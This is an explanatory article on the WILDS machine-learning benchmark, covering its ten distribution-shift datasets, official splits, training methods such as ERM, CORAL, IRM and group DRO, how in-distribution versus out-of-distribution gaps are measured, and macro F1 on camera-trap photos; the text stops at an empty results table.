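# The WILDS benchmark and how it compares methods for domain generalisation

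## What WILDS contains and what it tests

WILDS is a machine learning benchmark, a fixed set of data and scoring rules that researchers use to compare methods. Its ten datasets come from fields as varied as wildlife monitoring, pathology, drug discovery and code completion. Each one tests whether a model still works on data from a new source, such as a hospital or country that supplied none of the training data. A group led from Stanford University released the first version in December 2020.

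The usual way to test a model is to shuffle all the data, train on one part and test on the rest. The training and test data then have the same distribution, and the test score is a fair forecast of later performance as long as new data also comes from that distribution. In practice it often does not, and this mismatch between the training data and the data a model is later used on is called distribution shift.

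*A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, the slides for a conference talk by David, Kundaje and colleagues, uses camera traps to introduce the problem. These are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. Ecologists place them in forests and use a classifier to identify the animal in each photo. If a team trains its classifier on photos from 243 traps and then sets up 48 new ones, the light, camera angle, vegetation and mix of animals all differ at the new traps. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) suggests how this hurts a model. Each trap repeatedly photographs the same background and the same few animals, so a model can do well by learning to associate that background with a particular species, which is useless at a new trap. A standard model's macro F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, falls from 47.0 at familiar locations to 31.0 at new ones.

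### Domains and mixtures

In the terms of the benchmark, a camera trap is a domain: a group of data points that share a source. A hospital, a country or the author of a set of reviews can be a domain too. Koh and colleagues treat every data point as a triple $(x, y, d)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ the label that the model should predict and $d$ the domain. Each domain has its own distribution $P_d$ over inputs and labels. Training data and test data are both mixtures of these distributions, with different weights:

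$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

The weights in each sum are never negative and add up to one. To draw a training example, one picks a domain $d$ with probability $q_d^{\text{train}}$ and then draws an input and its label from $P_d$.

The same distributions $P_d$ appear in both sums, so only the weights shift. If a hospital changes its definition of a tumour halfway through the data, its $P_d$ changes and the formula no longer fits, unless the hospital is counted as two domains, one before the change and one after. The satellite dataset FMoW does something similar by treating different calendar years as different domains.

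The training domains are those with a positive training weight, and the test domains those with a positive test weight:

$$D^{\text{train}} = \{d : q_d^{\text{train}} > 0\}, \qquad D^{\text{test}} = \{d : q_d^{\text{test}} > 0\}$$

(The published paper has the test weights in both definitions. That must be a slip, because the two sets would then always be identical.)

In domain generalisation, the training and test domains do not overlap. With four camera traps, for example, the training weights could be (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) and the test weights (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). Knowing which trap took a test photo does not help by itself, because the training data has no photos from that trap.

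In a subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in the training data, and only the proportions change. Suppose that 95% of the comments in a training set mention no religion and 5% mention Islam, and that a toxicity classifier correctly labels 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. Its accuracy is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 60 = 88.5% on the training mixture, but 60% on a forum where every comment mentions Islam. Because the proportions in future data are not known in advance, WILDS uses accuracy on the worst subpopulation as the score for shifts of this type. Accuracy on any mixture of the same domains is a weighted average of the accuracies on each, so it cannot be lower than the worst of them. This lower bound may not hold for domains outside the list.

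Four of the datasets combine domain generalisation with subpopulation shift. In FMoW, each domain is a year and a region of the world. The test years are new, but all five regions occur in training, and the score is the accuracy in the worst region. PovertyMap tests on new countries, but both urban and rural places occur in training, and the score is for the worse of the two. In Amazon and Py150, the reviewers or code repositories in the test set are all new, and only the metric involves subpopulations. Amazon is scored on the reviewers for whom the model does badly, and Py150 on certain kinds of code token.

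In each of these settings, a training method may use the domain labels of the training data, but it may not use any test data, even unlabelled. Methods that use unlabelled test data belong to a related problem, domain adaptation.

### The ten datasets

Specialists in each field had collected the data for their own purposes. The WILDS group reduced the datasets, split them into new training and test sets, and chose one official metric for each. The table lists the ten datasets in the 2021 conference version.

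| Dataset | Input | Label | Domain | Number of domains | Type of shift | Official metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | Camera-trap photo | One of 182 classes (species, or "empty") | Camera trap | 323 | Domain generalisation | Macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | Patch of a lymph-node slide | Tumour or no tumour | Hospital | 5 | Domain generalisation | Average accuracy |
| RxRx1 | Microscope image of cells | One of 1,139 genetic treatments | Experimental batch | 51 | Domain generalisation | Average accuracy |
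| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecule, as a graph of atoms and bonds | Results of 128 laboratory tests | Molecular scaffold (a cluster of molecules with similar structure) | 120,084 | Domain generalisation | Average precision, averaged over the tests |
| GlobalWheat | Photo of a wheat field from above | Boxes around the wheat heads | Image session (one place, time and sensor) | 47 | Domain generalisation | Detection accuracy, averaged over sessions |
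| CivilComments | Online comment | Toxic or not | Demographic identities that the comment mentions | 16 groups | Subpopulation shift | Worst-group accuracy |
| FMoW | Satellite image | One of 62 types of building or land use | Year and region | 16 years, 5 regions | Hybrid | Worst-region accuracy |
| PovertyMap | Satellite image | Index of household wealth | Country, and urban or rural | 23 countries, 2 types of area | Hybrid | Lower of the urban and rural correlations |
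| Amazon | Product review | Star rating, 1 to 5 | Reviewer | 3,920 | Hybrid | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
| Py150 | Python source code | Next token | Code repository | 8,421 | Hybrid | Accuracy on class and method names |

The 16 domains of CivilComments are groups formed by combining eight identities (such as female, Muslim or Black) with two labels, toxic and non-toxic. The groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities, and many comments mention none and belong to no group. Amazon's 3,920 domains are 1,252 training reviewers and two further sets of 1,334 reviewers each. Koh and colleagues list 2,586 in their overview, which leaves out one of the sets of 1,334, and elsewhere mention 5,008 training reviewers. The latter figure cannot be right for this version. Each training reviewer has at least 75 reviews in the training set, so 5,008 reviewers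 would have at least 375,600 reviews, but the set has 245,502. For Py150 they give 8,421 repositories, but the parts of the dataset add up to 8,209.

WILDS uses nine different metrics for its ten datasets, and much of the variety reflects different choices about what should count equally. Average accuracy gives each image the same weight. Macro F1 gives each species the same weight, however rare. The wheat metric gives each image session the same weight, because some sessions have more than ten times as many images as others. The worst-case metrics count only the weakest group. WILDS has no meaningful overall score, because macro F1, accuracy and correlation are different quantities and cannot be usefully averaged.

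Py150 consists of 150,000 Python files from GitHub. The model reads the code up to some point and predicts the next token (a name, bracket, keyword or the like), as an autocomplete tool does. The official metric counts only the names of classes and methods, because an earlier study of programmers at work found that they use autocomplete mostly for these. Such names make up 857,413 of the 7,340,433 tokens in the test set, or about 12%, while punctuation makes up nearly a third.

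A standard model gets 74.5% of all tokens right in repositories that it knows from training and 69.6% in new ones, a drop of 4.9 points. On class and method names alone, the drop is 7.5 points, from 75.4% to 67.9%. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to tokens that every repository shares, such as brackets, whereas method names change between projects. The official metric counts only class and method names, which the shift affects more. Because it ignores the other 88% of tokens, a method that made the model worse at literals and keywords but left names alone would keep its score.

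The baseline model for Py150, CodeGPT, was pretrained on CodeSearchNet, a collection of code that overlaps with Py150. WILDS therefore puts every Py150 repository that also appears in CodeSearchNet into the training set and draws the test repositories from the remainder, so that the test repositories don't overlap with CodeSearchNet.

WILDS had seven datasets in December 2020. RxRx1, GlobalWheat and Py150 joined for the version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2021. Some older datasets also changed between these versions. Amazon shrank from about 1.4 million reviews to 539,502, and iWildCam lost some photos and had several of its classes redefined. Scores from the first version are therefore not directly comparable with later ones. In December 2021 the group added unlabelled data, for methods that can learn from inputs alone. The documentation for version 2.0.0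 of the WILDS software package lists such data for all ten datasets except RxRx1 and Py150.

### How the group chose them

Koh and colleagues used three criteria to choose datasets. First, the shift had to cause a substantial drop in the performance of standard models. Second, the metric and the division into training and test data had to correspond to a real use, which the group worked out with people from the field. Third, the training data had to come from several domains and carry domain labels, a criterion they call potential leverage. They required this because no method can cope with arbitrary shifts. With photos from 243 camera traps, for example, a method has at least some chance of learning which features of a photo vary with the trap and which belong to the animal.

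The researchers also considered several datasets that they left out of WILDS. In BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes, they found no substantial drop in performance at identifying the objects in an image when the weather, time of day or place changed. On records of police stops in New York, models' accuracy differed widely between racial groups. Those differences remained when the researchers trained models specifically on the people for whom accuracy was lowest, so the shift could not be the cause, and noisier data for some groups seemed a likelier explanation. They left out a genomics dataset partly because no model could fit all its cell types at once, even when trained on every type.

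The ten WILDS datasets are hard cases for testing methods. Each had to show a large drop in performance to be included, so we can't use them to estimate how common large drops are among real shifts.

The criterion of realism was a response to the benchmarks of the time, most of which tested object recognition in pictures. Many used artificial shifts. Colored MNIST changes the colours of handwritten digits, ImageNet-C adds noise and blur to photographs, and Waterbirds pastes birds onto new backgrounds. Others used real pictures but split them in ways that few applications would. One PACS task, for instance, is to classify photos after training on cartoons and other stylised images. Koh and colleagues compare this with training a pedestrian detector only on daytime photos and testing it only at night, when anyone building a detector for real use would collect both.

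The WILDS paper acknowledges that these benchmarks are easy to control and convenient for developing methods, but questions whether progress on them carries over to shifts that arise in practice. It cites earlier work in which models withstood corrupted images but failed on images from a different dataset, and a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently harmed it on satellite images. Such cases are a good argument for testing on shifts from practice, but they do not prove that the ten shifts in WILDS are representative, and the paper describes realism as a matter of degree. For example, ecologists often want to know how many animals of each species live in an area, and classifying single photos is only a step towards that.

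### The official splits

A split is a part of the data with a fixed purpose. Two abbreviations help here. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data from a shifted one. The full set of splits has five members, here with the numbers for the camera traps:

| Split | Name in the package | Camera-trap data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
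| Training | train | 129,809 photos from 243 traps | Fitting the model |
| OOD validation | val | 14,961 photos from 32 other traps | Choosing settings and deciding when to stop training |
| OOD test | test | 42,791 photos from 48 further traps | The official score |
| ID validation | id_val | 7,314 photos from the training traps, on other days | Comparison with the OOD validation score |
| ID test | id_test | 8,154 photos from the training traps, on other days | Comparison with the official score |

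The OOD validation set uses camera traps that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. Researchers can therefore use it to estimate how a model will perform on new traps, and can compare many settings without using the test set.

Not every dataset has all five splits. According to the WILDS documentation, Camelyon17 has no ID test set, RxRx1 has no ID validation set, and OGB-MolPCBA and CivilComments have neither. An ID test set for Camelyon17 would contain random patches from slides whose other patches are in the training set, but in practice a pathologist would never have labels for only a scattered half of a slide. In OGB-MolPCBA, a training scaffold has only 7.8 molecules on average, which leaves few to hold out. The validation comments in CivilComments already follow the training distribution, and the shift appears only when the groups are examined separately. PovertyMap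 is small enough that WILDS divides its countries in five different ways, called folds, and each result is the average over all five.

The datasets also differ in how far the OOD test data are from the training data. For iWildCam and Amazon, the WILDS team chose the test traps and reviewers at random, so they resemble the training ones as much as any new trap or reviewer would. For other datasets, the team deliberately made the test harder. Camelyon17's test hospital is the one whose slides looked most unlike the others. OGB-MolPCBA puts the scaffolds with the most molecules in the training set and only single-molecule scaffolds in the test set. GlobalWheat's training images come from fields in Europe and its test images from North America and Australia, while FMoW's training images date from before 2013 and its test images from 2016 and after. A Camelyon17 result therefore measures performance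 at one unusual hospital, whereas iWildCam's 48 test traps are closer to a representative sample.

### Four ways of training

The paper compares ordinary training with three methods that use domain labels. All of them start from a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, but differ in how they use it.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the ordinary way. It looks for the model with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

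$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i)$$

The domain $d$ does not appear in this formula, so a domain with more examples has more weight. In iWildCam, the number of photos per camera trap ranges from 1 to 8,494.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, adds a penalty to the loss. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, and bases its prediction on them. CORAL calculates the mean and covariance of the features for each domain and penalises differences between domains. This pushes the network to discard information that identifies the camera trap, such as a greenish tint. The method can do harm when domains differ in content. If one trap sees mostly ocelots and another mostly cows, the features that distinguish ocelots from cows will have different means in the two domains, so the penalty discourages the network from using them.

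Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) also adds a penalty, but a less sweeping one. It lets the features have different distributions in different domains, and asks only that the same simple classifier on top of them be the best one everywhere. Take a feature for "dense ferns". If ferns go with curassows at one trap and with monkeys at another, the best classifier for the one trap differs from the best for the other, and the penalty rises. Both CORAL and IRM thus minimise

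$$\text{loss} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

where the researcher chooses $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ the penalty has no effect.

Group DRO, for group distributionally robust optimisation, adds nothing to the loss and instead replaces the average by a maximum. It minimises the loss of whichever training domain currently has the highest:

$$\max_{d \in D^{\text{train}}} \text{loss}_d$$

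This matches the worst-case scores for subpopulation shift, where the training domains are also the test domains. The match is weaker in domain generalisation. On Camelyon17, for example, the method focuses on the hardest of the three training hospitals, but the test hospital may not be hard in the same way.

For these three methods, the WILDS code samples every domain equally often, regardless of its size. CORAL and IRM therefore differ from ERM in the penalty and the reweighting, and Koh and colleagues attribute both methods' gains on CivilComments to the reweighting. The methods also need domains that do not overlap. Because the identity groups in CivilComments overlap, Koh and colleagues instead used four coarser domains, based on whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions Black identity.

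On Py150, IRM narrows the gap between familiar and new repositories from 7.5 points to 3.0, but it lowers accuracy on both. IRM scores 67.3% on familiar repositories and 64.3% on new ones, compared with 75.4% and 67.9% for ERM. A smaller gap is therefore not enough to show that such a penalty helps, since a programmer would be better off with ERM on either kind of repository.

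## What the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores measures

The gap is a model's in-distribution (ID) score minus its out-of-distribution (OOD) score on the same metric. It measures the effect of the distribution shift only if the ID score comes from a suitable comparison, which is difficult to find. That effect is the number of points the model loses because its test data come from new cameras, hospitals or countries.

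### Shift and difficulty

GlobalWheat, for example, has training fields in Europe and test fields elsewhere. The ID score usually comes from testing the trained model on held-out European images, so the ID and OOD scores come from the same model but different images. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and tightly packed wheat heads are harder to tell apart. If the test fields are denser, a model will score lower on them even if it trained only on images from those fields, so the shift is not the cause of the lower score.

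To separate the two effects, write $S(A \to B)$ for the score of a model that trains on data from distribution $A$ and is tested on new data from $B$. The usual gap then has two parts:

$$S(\text{train} \to \text{train}) - S(\text{train} \to \text{test}) = \underbrace{S(\text{train} \to \text{train}) - S(\text{test} \to \text{test})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{S(\text{test} \to \text{test}) - S(\text{train} \to \text{test})}_{\text{effect of the shift}}$$

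The usual gap between ID and OOD scores combines the difference in difficulty between the two distributions with the effect of the shift. The difference in difficulty compares two models, each trained and tested on its own distribution, so it involves no shift. The effect of the shift compares models trained on different distributions but tested on the same data. Because the difference in difficulty can be positive or negative, the usual gap can be larger or smaller than the effect of the shift. Koh and colleagues therefore argue that the ID score should come from the test distribution wherever this is practical.

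Most of a drop in score can come from the new test set being harder. ImageNet-v2 is a second test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. Its makers tried to match the original in quality, but models score 11 to 14 points lower on it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the quality of the images again and corrected a statistical bias in the matching. After the correction, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

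### Five ways to get an ID score

Koh and colleagues describe five ID settings, which differ in the data a model trains on and the data it is tested on.

| ID setting | Training data | Test data | Main drawback | Likely error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test distribution only | Official test set | Needs a second, equally large training set from the test distribution | None with equal training sets, too small otherwise |
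| Mixed-to-test | Training and test distributions | Official test set, or part of it | Uses up test data for training | Too small |
| Train-to-train | Official training set | Held-out data from the training distribution | Does not control for difficulty | Either way |
| Average | Official training set | All groups together, for comparison with the worst group | Does not control for difficulty | Usually too large |
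| Random split | Random sample of all data | Another random sample of all data | Does not control for difficulty | Either way |

The test-to-test comparison measures the effect of the shift exactly as defined above. WILDS does not use it for any of its ten datasets, because the official training set holds most of the data, leaving too little to train a comparable model on the test distribution.

Mixed-to-test is the practical substitute for a test-to-test comparison. WILDS usually moves part of the test set into the training set, removes a similar number of the original training examples, and tests on the remaining test data. For GlobalWheat and Camelyon17, it also scores the ordinary model on this smaller test set, so both scores come from the same data. For RxRx1 and PovertyMap, the ordinary model's score comes from the full test set, but the smaller set should be a fair sample of it. The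 mixed model has to fit two distributions at once, so its score is probably lower than a test-to-test score would be. Mixed-to-test also checks whether a single model can do well on both distributions. If it can't, a better training method is unlikely to close the gap.

The train-to-train comparison needs no labels from the test distribution and no second model. It works best when there are many domains and the test domains are chosen at random, as with camera traps and code repositories. Even then, the sets can differ a good deal. On iWildCam, the standard model's macro F1 is 37.4 on the validation set of new traps and 31.0 on the test set of new traps, although both sets were chosen at random. Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to the different mix of species. They expect the iWildCam gap to remain under a stricter comparison, but they did not run one.

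The average setting compares accuracy over all examples with accuracy on the worst-performing group, and some group has the lowest accuracy even without a distribution shift. The random split shuffles all the data before dividing it. WILDS uses it only for OGB-MolPCBA, where it probably makes the gap too small.

### The gaps on the ten datasets

The table gives the scores of standard models trained with ERM. All scores are on a scale of 0 to 100 except those for PovertyMap, which are correlations.

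| Dataset | Metric | ID setting | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | Macro F1 | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Average accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | Average accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Detection accuracy, averaged over sessions | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
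| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Amazon | 10th-percentile accuracy | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150 | Accuracy on class and method names | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

We can't use these gaps to rank the shifts by severity, because the datasets use different metrics and the models start from different scores. A drop of 0.15 in a correlation has no equivalent in points of accuracy. The score falls by more points on Camelyon17 than on iWildCam (22.9 against 16.0), but the iWildCam drop is a larger share of the ID score (34% against 25%).

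The choice of ID setting can also change which dataset has the larger gap. FMoW's mixed-to-test gap of 16.3 points is smaller than Camelyon17's train-to-train gap of 22.9, but FMoW's train-to-train gap is 26.0, larger than Camelyon17's. Camelyon17's gap shrinks to 11.9 points in a mixed-to-test comparison that adds one slide from the test hospital to the training set.

FMoW's train-to-train gap compares accuracy in two different regions, because the worst region changes between the two test sets. On images from before 2013, the standard model does worst in Europe, at about 58%, and gets 69.1% in Africa. On images from 2016 onwards, it does worst in Africa, at 32.3%. The gap between the two worst-region scores is 26.0 points, but accuracy in Africa falls by 36.8 points.

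The gap also depends on how the model was trained. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), the paper on WILDS's unlabelled data, includes new ERM runs. On Camelyon17, the gap was 15.0 points without data augmentation (random changes to the training images, here including their colours) and 8.6 with it. On iWildCam, adding labelled photos from 3,215 more camera traps raised both scores and narrowed the gap from 14.8 to 10.6.

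The gaps in the table also depend on tuning, because Koh and colleagues chose the training settings that did best on the OOD validation set, even for the ID scores. They say that this makes the gaps slightly too small. On five of the six datasets they checked, tuning on ID data raises the ID score by at most 0.6 points, or 0.03 for PovertyMap's correlation. But the effect is much larger on Camelyon17, where ID accuracy rises from 93.2% to 98.7%.

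### Two cases: wheat and cells

On GlobalWheat, the standard model scores 77.1% on held-out European images and 51.2% on the official test set, a train-to-train gap of 25.9 points. For the mixed-to-test comparison, Koh and colleagues replaced some of the original training images with half the images from every test session. A model trained on this mixed set scored 63.3% on the other half of the test images, where the standard model scored 49.6%, a gap of 13.7 points.

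On this half of the test set, the train-to-train gap would be 77.1 − 49.6 = 27.5 points. Difficulty accounts for 77.1 − 63.3 = 13.8 of them and the shift for 63.3 − 49.6 = 13.7. The usual train-to-train comparison therefore makes the effect of the shift look about twice as large as the mixed-to-test comparison does. The true effect may be somewhat larger than 13.7 points, because mixed-to-test gaps tend to be too small.

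The scores for single sessions show that difficulty and shift can vary separately:

| Test session | Mixed-to-test | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon, Canada | 78.3 | 77.1 | 1.2 |
| Kansas, 25 May 2017, grain-filling stage | 73.3 | 48.9 | 24.4 |
| Arizona, 20 March 2020 | 34.7 | 16.0 | 18.7 |

The Kansas images are fairly easy for a model trained on some of them, but the model trained without them does badly there. The Arizona images are hard for both models because the photos have strong contrast and leaves cover some of the wheat heads. A low OOD score alone would not distinguish these two cases. The scores come from only 48 images from the Kansas session and 53 from the Arizona session.

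On RxRx1, by contrast, the usual comparison understates the loss of accuracy caused by the shift. The standard model identifies 35.9% of the treatments on held-out images from the training batches and 29.9% on the test batches, a gap of 6.0 points. When half of the test images replace some of the training images, accuracy on the other half is 39.8%, and the gap grows to 9.9 points. The test batches are thus easier than the training batches for a model trained on both.

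Koh and colleagues explain the 3.9-point difference mainly by cell type. The model does best on the most common type, HUVEC, and worse on the rarest, U2OS. But HUVEC makes up 48% of the training batches (16 of 33) and 50% of the test batches (7 of 14), while U2OS makes up 9% (3 of 33) and 7% (1 of 14). These shares are too similar to explain so large a difference. If accuracy on each cell type stayed the same, a two-point change in the mix could move the average by at most two points, and only if the model got every HUVEC image right and every U2OS image wrong. About half of the difference, and probably more, must have another cause, such as clearer images in some batches.

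### What else goes into an ID score

Near-copies in the training set also raise both ID scores in RxRx1. The laboratory photographed each well (a small compartment with one treatment) at two spots. An ID test image shows one spot and the training set includes an image of the other, so the model has already trained on cells from the same well.

PovertyMap has a similar overlap, because satellite images of neighbouring villages can show some of the same land. The study that first used these data did not split overlapping images between training and test sets, and it found a much smaller drop between familiar and new countries. Koh and colleagues allow the overlap and argue that memorising locations is a reasonable strategy within a country, since further surveys would cover more of the land. This is fair for measuring how well a model can fill in the map of a country that already has many surveys.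 The ID score is probably too optimistic for a district far from any surveyed village.

FMoW shows how far a mixed-to-test comparison can understate the effect of a shift. The mixed model's training set replaces some older images with newer ones, and the model reaches 48.6% in the worst region. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, a model trained on all the older images plus labelled images from the test period reached 58.7%, compared with 34.8% for ERM without the extra images. The 23.9-point difference is an upper estimate of the shift's effect, because some of it comes from having more training data.

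The same paper reports a very different result from a comparable experiment on Amazon. Adding labelled reviews by the test reviewers raised 10th-percentile accuracy only from 54.2% to 56.4%, so most of Amazon's 18.1-point gap seems to come from something other than unfamiliar reviewers.

All these comparisons require enough labels from the test distribution to train on. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) proposes an analysis for cases where there are only enough to evaluate a model. In its example, a model trained on data from West Virginia is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the new one, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's expected loss on an input $x$ under each. The method evaluates both on a shared distribution of inputs, $S$:

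$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P])}_{\text{change in inputs, } P \text{ to } S} + \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_P])}_{\text{change in labels for the same inputs}} + \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q])}_{\text{change in inputs, } S \text{ to } Q}$$

This analysis explains why one fixed model does worse in Maryland. It doesn't show how well a model trained in Maryland would do, so it counts both harder inputs and unfamiliar inputs as a change in inputs. It therefore can't replace a mixed-to-test comparison. Such methods are also hard to apply to most WILDS datasets. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), which presents a more detailed breakdown, notes that its method must first reduce images and text to a few numbers or to interpretable concepts.

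### The datasets left out

Koh and colleagues also tested shifts that they did not include in WILDS. On BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, models had to identify which of nine kinds of object appear in a photo. A model trained on day and night photos was 87.1% accurate on a similar mixture and 89.7% on photos not taken in the daytime. A model trained on photos from New York was 87.9% accurate there and 86.9% in California.

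Both are train-to-train comparisons, so easier test photos could have hidden some loss of accuracy from the shift. The effect of a shift also depends on the task. Earlier studies of the same data found clear drops at night when models had to locate or outline objects. Koh and colleagues suggest that tail lights are enough to recognise that a car is present, but not to draw an accurate box around it.

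A train-to-train comparison can miss most of the accuracy lost to a distribution shift, as it did for one shift between product categories on Amazon. A model trained on reviews from four categories, including books and electronics, was 75.4% accurate on new reviews from those categories and 75.2% accurate on clothing reviews, a drop of only 0.2 points. A model trained on clothing reviews was 83.0% accurate on the same clothing reviews, so the shift lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. Most other categories had smaller gaps or none, but some of their comparison models had far fewer reviews to train on, which could have hidden a drop.

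In Yelp reviews, accuracy was 71.5% on average and 56.0% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. This gap of 15.5 points is close to Amazon's 18.1, but Koh and colleagues call the variation on Yelp modest because much of it could arise by chance. With only 25 test reviews per person, the 10th percentile would be 60.1% even if the model were equally accurate for everyone, not far above the actual 56.0%. Amazon has 75 test reviews per person, and equal accuracy would put its 10th percentile at 65.4%, well above the actual 53.8%.

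The genomics dataset, which covers where the proteins MAX and JUND bind to DNA in different types of cell, is one of the few with a test-to-test comparison. With liver cells as the test domain, the train-to-train gaps for MAX and JUND were 23.3 and 24.4 points of average precision. They shrank to 12.6 and 13.7 points when the ID model was also trained on liver cells. The liver data are noisier, so the task is harder there even without a shift.

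When each cell type served in turn as the test domain, the correction for JUND widened the gap from 11.2 points to 19.5 instead of narrowing it. A model fitted to a single cell type did much better than one fitted to several.

For the New York police stops, the task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. At a threshold where the model found 60% of all weapons, its precision (the share of flagged people who had a weapon) was 13.5% for Black pedestrians and 36.2% for white pedestrians. Training on the same number of stops, but only of Black pedestrians, gave a precision of 13.1% for that group. Precision in the Bronx, the lowest of any borough, went from 7.5% to 7.4% when the model was trained only on stops there.

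These groups were not rare in the full dataset either, since more than 90% of the stops involved Black or Hispanic people. Koh and colleagues suggest that biased policing may have made the data on them noisier. The metric also explains part of the difference. Stopped Black people were one-fifth as likely as stopped white people to have a weapon, and precision falls when weapons are rarer, even if a model distinguishes people with weapons from those without equally well in both groups.

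### What selection does to general claims

The WILDS datasets can't show how common large performance drops are, even if the rejected shifts are included, because the WILDS team often started from data in which earlier studies had already reported such drops.

WILDS includes only datasets on which ERM does badly under the shift, which gives other methods an advantage in the comparison. If they still fail to beat ERM, that is stronger evidence against them than the same failure on randomly chosen shifts would be. But a method that does well on WILDS might still do harm where the shift is mild. For example, ERM loses at most 1.1 points between older and newer Amazon reviews in a test-to-test comparison, so another method has little to gain there and could easily do worse.

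## Macro F1 and the camera-trap images

iWildCam2020-WILDS, the camera-trap dataset, has 203,029 photos from several countries. One of its 182 classes is "empty", for photos without an animal, and makes up about a third of the dataset. The next most common are ocellated turkey (8%), great curassow (6%), impala (4%) and black-fronted duiker (4%). The ten most common classes together account for about 69% of the photos, which leaves 31% for the other 172. The cameras are uneven too, with a mean of 629 photos per camera but a median of only 194.

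The photos come from a 2020 competition on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests, which focused on average accuracy. Koh and colleagues also report accuracy, but they made macro F1 the official metric because it better reflects performance on rare species. They argue that protected and endangered species, which are rare, are often the most important to monitor, while common species fill most of the photos and largely determine the accuracy. A model that labelled every photo "empty" would be right on about 34% of the dataset, but its macro F1 would be about 0.3 out of 100.

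A species can be rare in the dataset without being endangered, since it may live where there are few cameras. Macro F1 gives such a species the same weight as a threatened one, which is a weak point in the argument.

### Precision, recall and F1

F1 is a score for a single class. For the class "ocelot", a true positive (TP) is an ocelot photo that the model labels "ocelot". A false positive (FP) is any other photo that it labels "ocelot", and a false negative (FN) is an ocelot photo that it labels as something else. Precision is the share of the model's "ocelot" labels that are correct. Recall is the share of ocelot photos that the model labels "ocelot".

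$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is lower than the ordinary average whenever they differ:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

With a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, for example, F1 is 67%, compared with an ordinary average of 75%. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over a set of classes $C$:

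$$\text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} F_{1,c}$$

The number of photos in a class does not appear in this formula, so "empty" counts no more than a species with one photo.

### Two ocelots in a hundred photos

Suppose a test set has 90 empty photos, 8 of deer and 2 of ocelots. Model A labels both ocelots as deer and gets everything else right. Model B gets every animal right but labels 10 of the empty photos as ocelots.

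| Class | Photos | A: precision | A: recall | A: F1 | B: precision | B: recall | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Deer | 8 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ocelot | 2 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Model A has the higher accuracy, 98% against 90%, but Model B has the higher macro F1, 0.74 against 0.63. (A's precision for ocelots is undefined because it never uses that label, but the formula with counts still gives an F1 of 0.)

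If Model A instead gets one of the two ocelot photos right, its accuracy rises by one point, to 99%. Its F1 rises from 0 to 0.67 for ocelots and from 0.89 to 0.94 for deer, so its macro F1 rises from 0.63 to 0.87, which moves it ahead of Model B.

For someone looking for ocelots, the original Model A is useless, since both ocelots are among ten photos labelled "deer". With Model B, that person checks twelve photos and finds both. But macro F1 does not show that Model B's errors are the more convenient kind, because a model with perfect precision that found only one ocelot in six would also have an F1 of 0.29 for the class. Average recall over the classes would help, since it is 0.67 for Model A and 0.96 for Model B.

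Ocelots are rare in this example, but in iWildCam they make up about 3% of the photos and are among the ten most common classes. This means many other classes are much smaller.

### The baselines on both metrics

Koh and colleagues trained each of their methods three times on iWildCam. The table gives the average scores, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last row is ERM with the training photos reweighted so that every class counts equally.

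| Method | Macro F1, ID test | Macro F1, OOD test | Accuracy, ID test | Accuracy, OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
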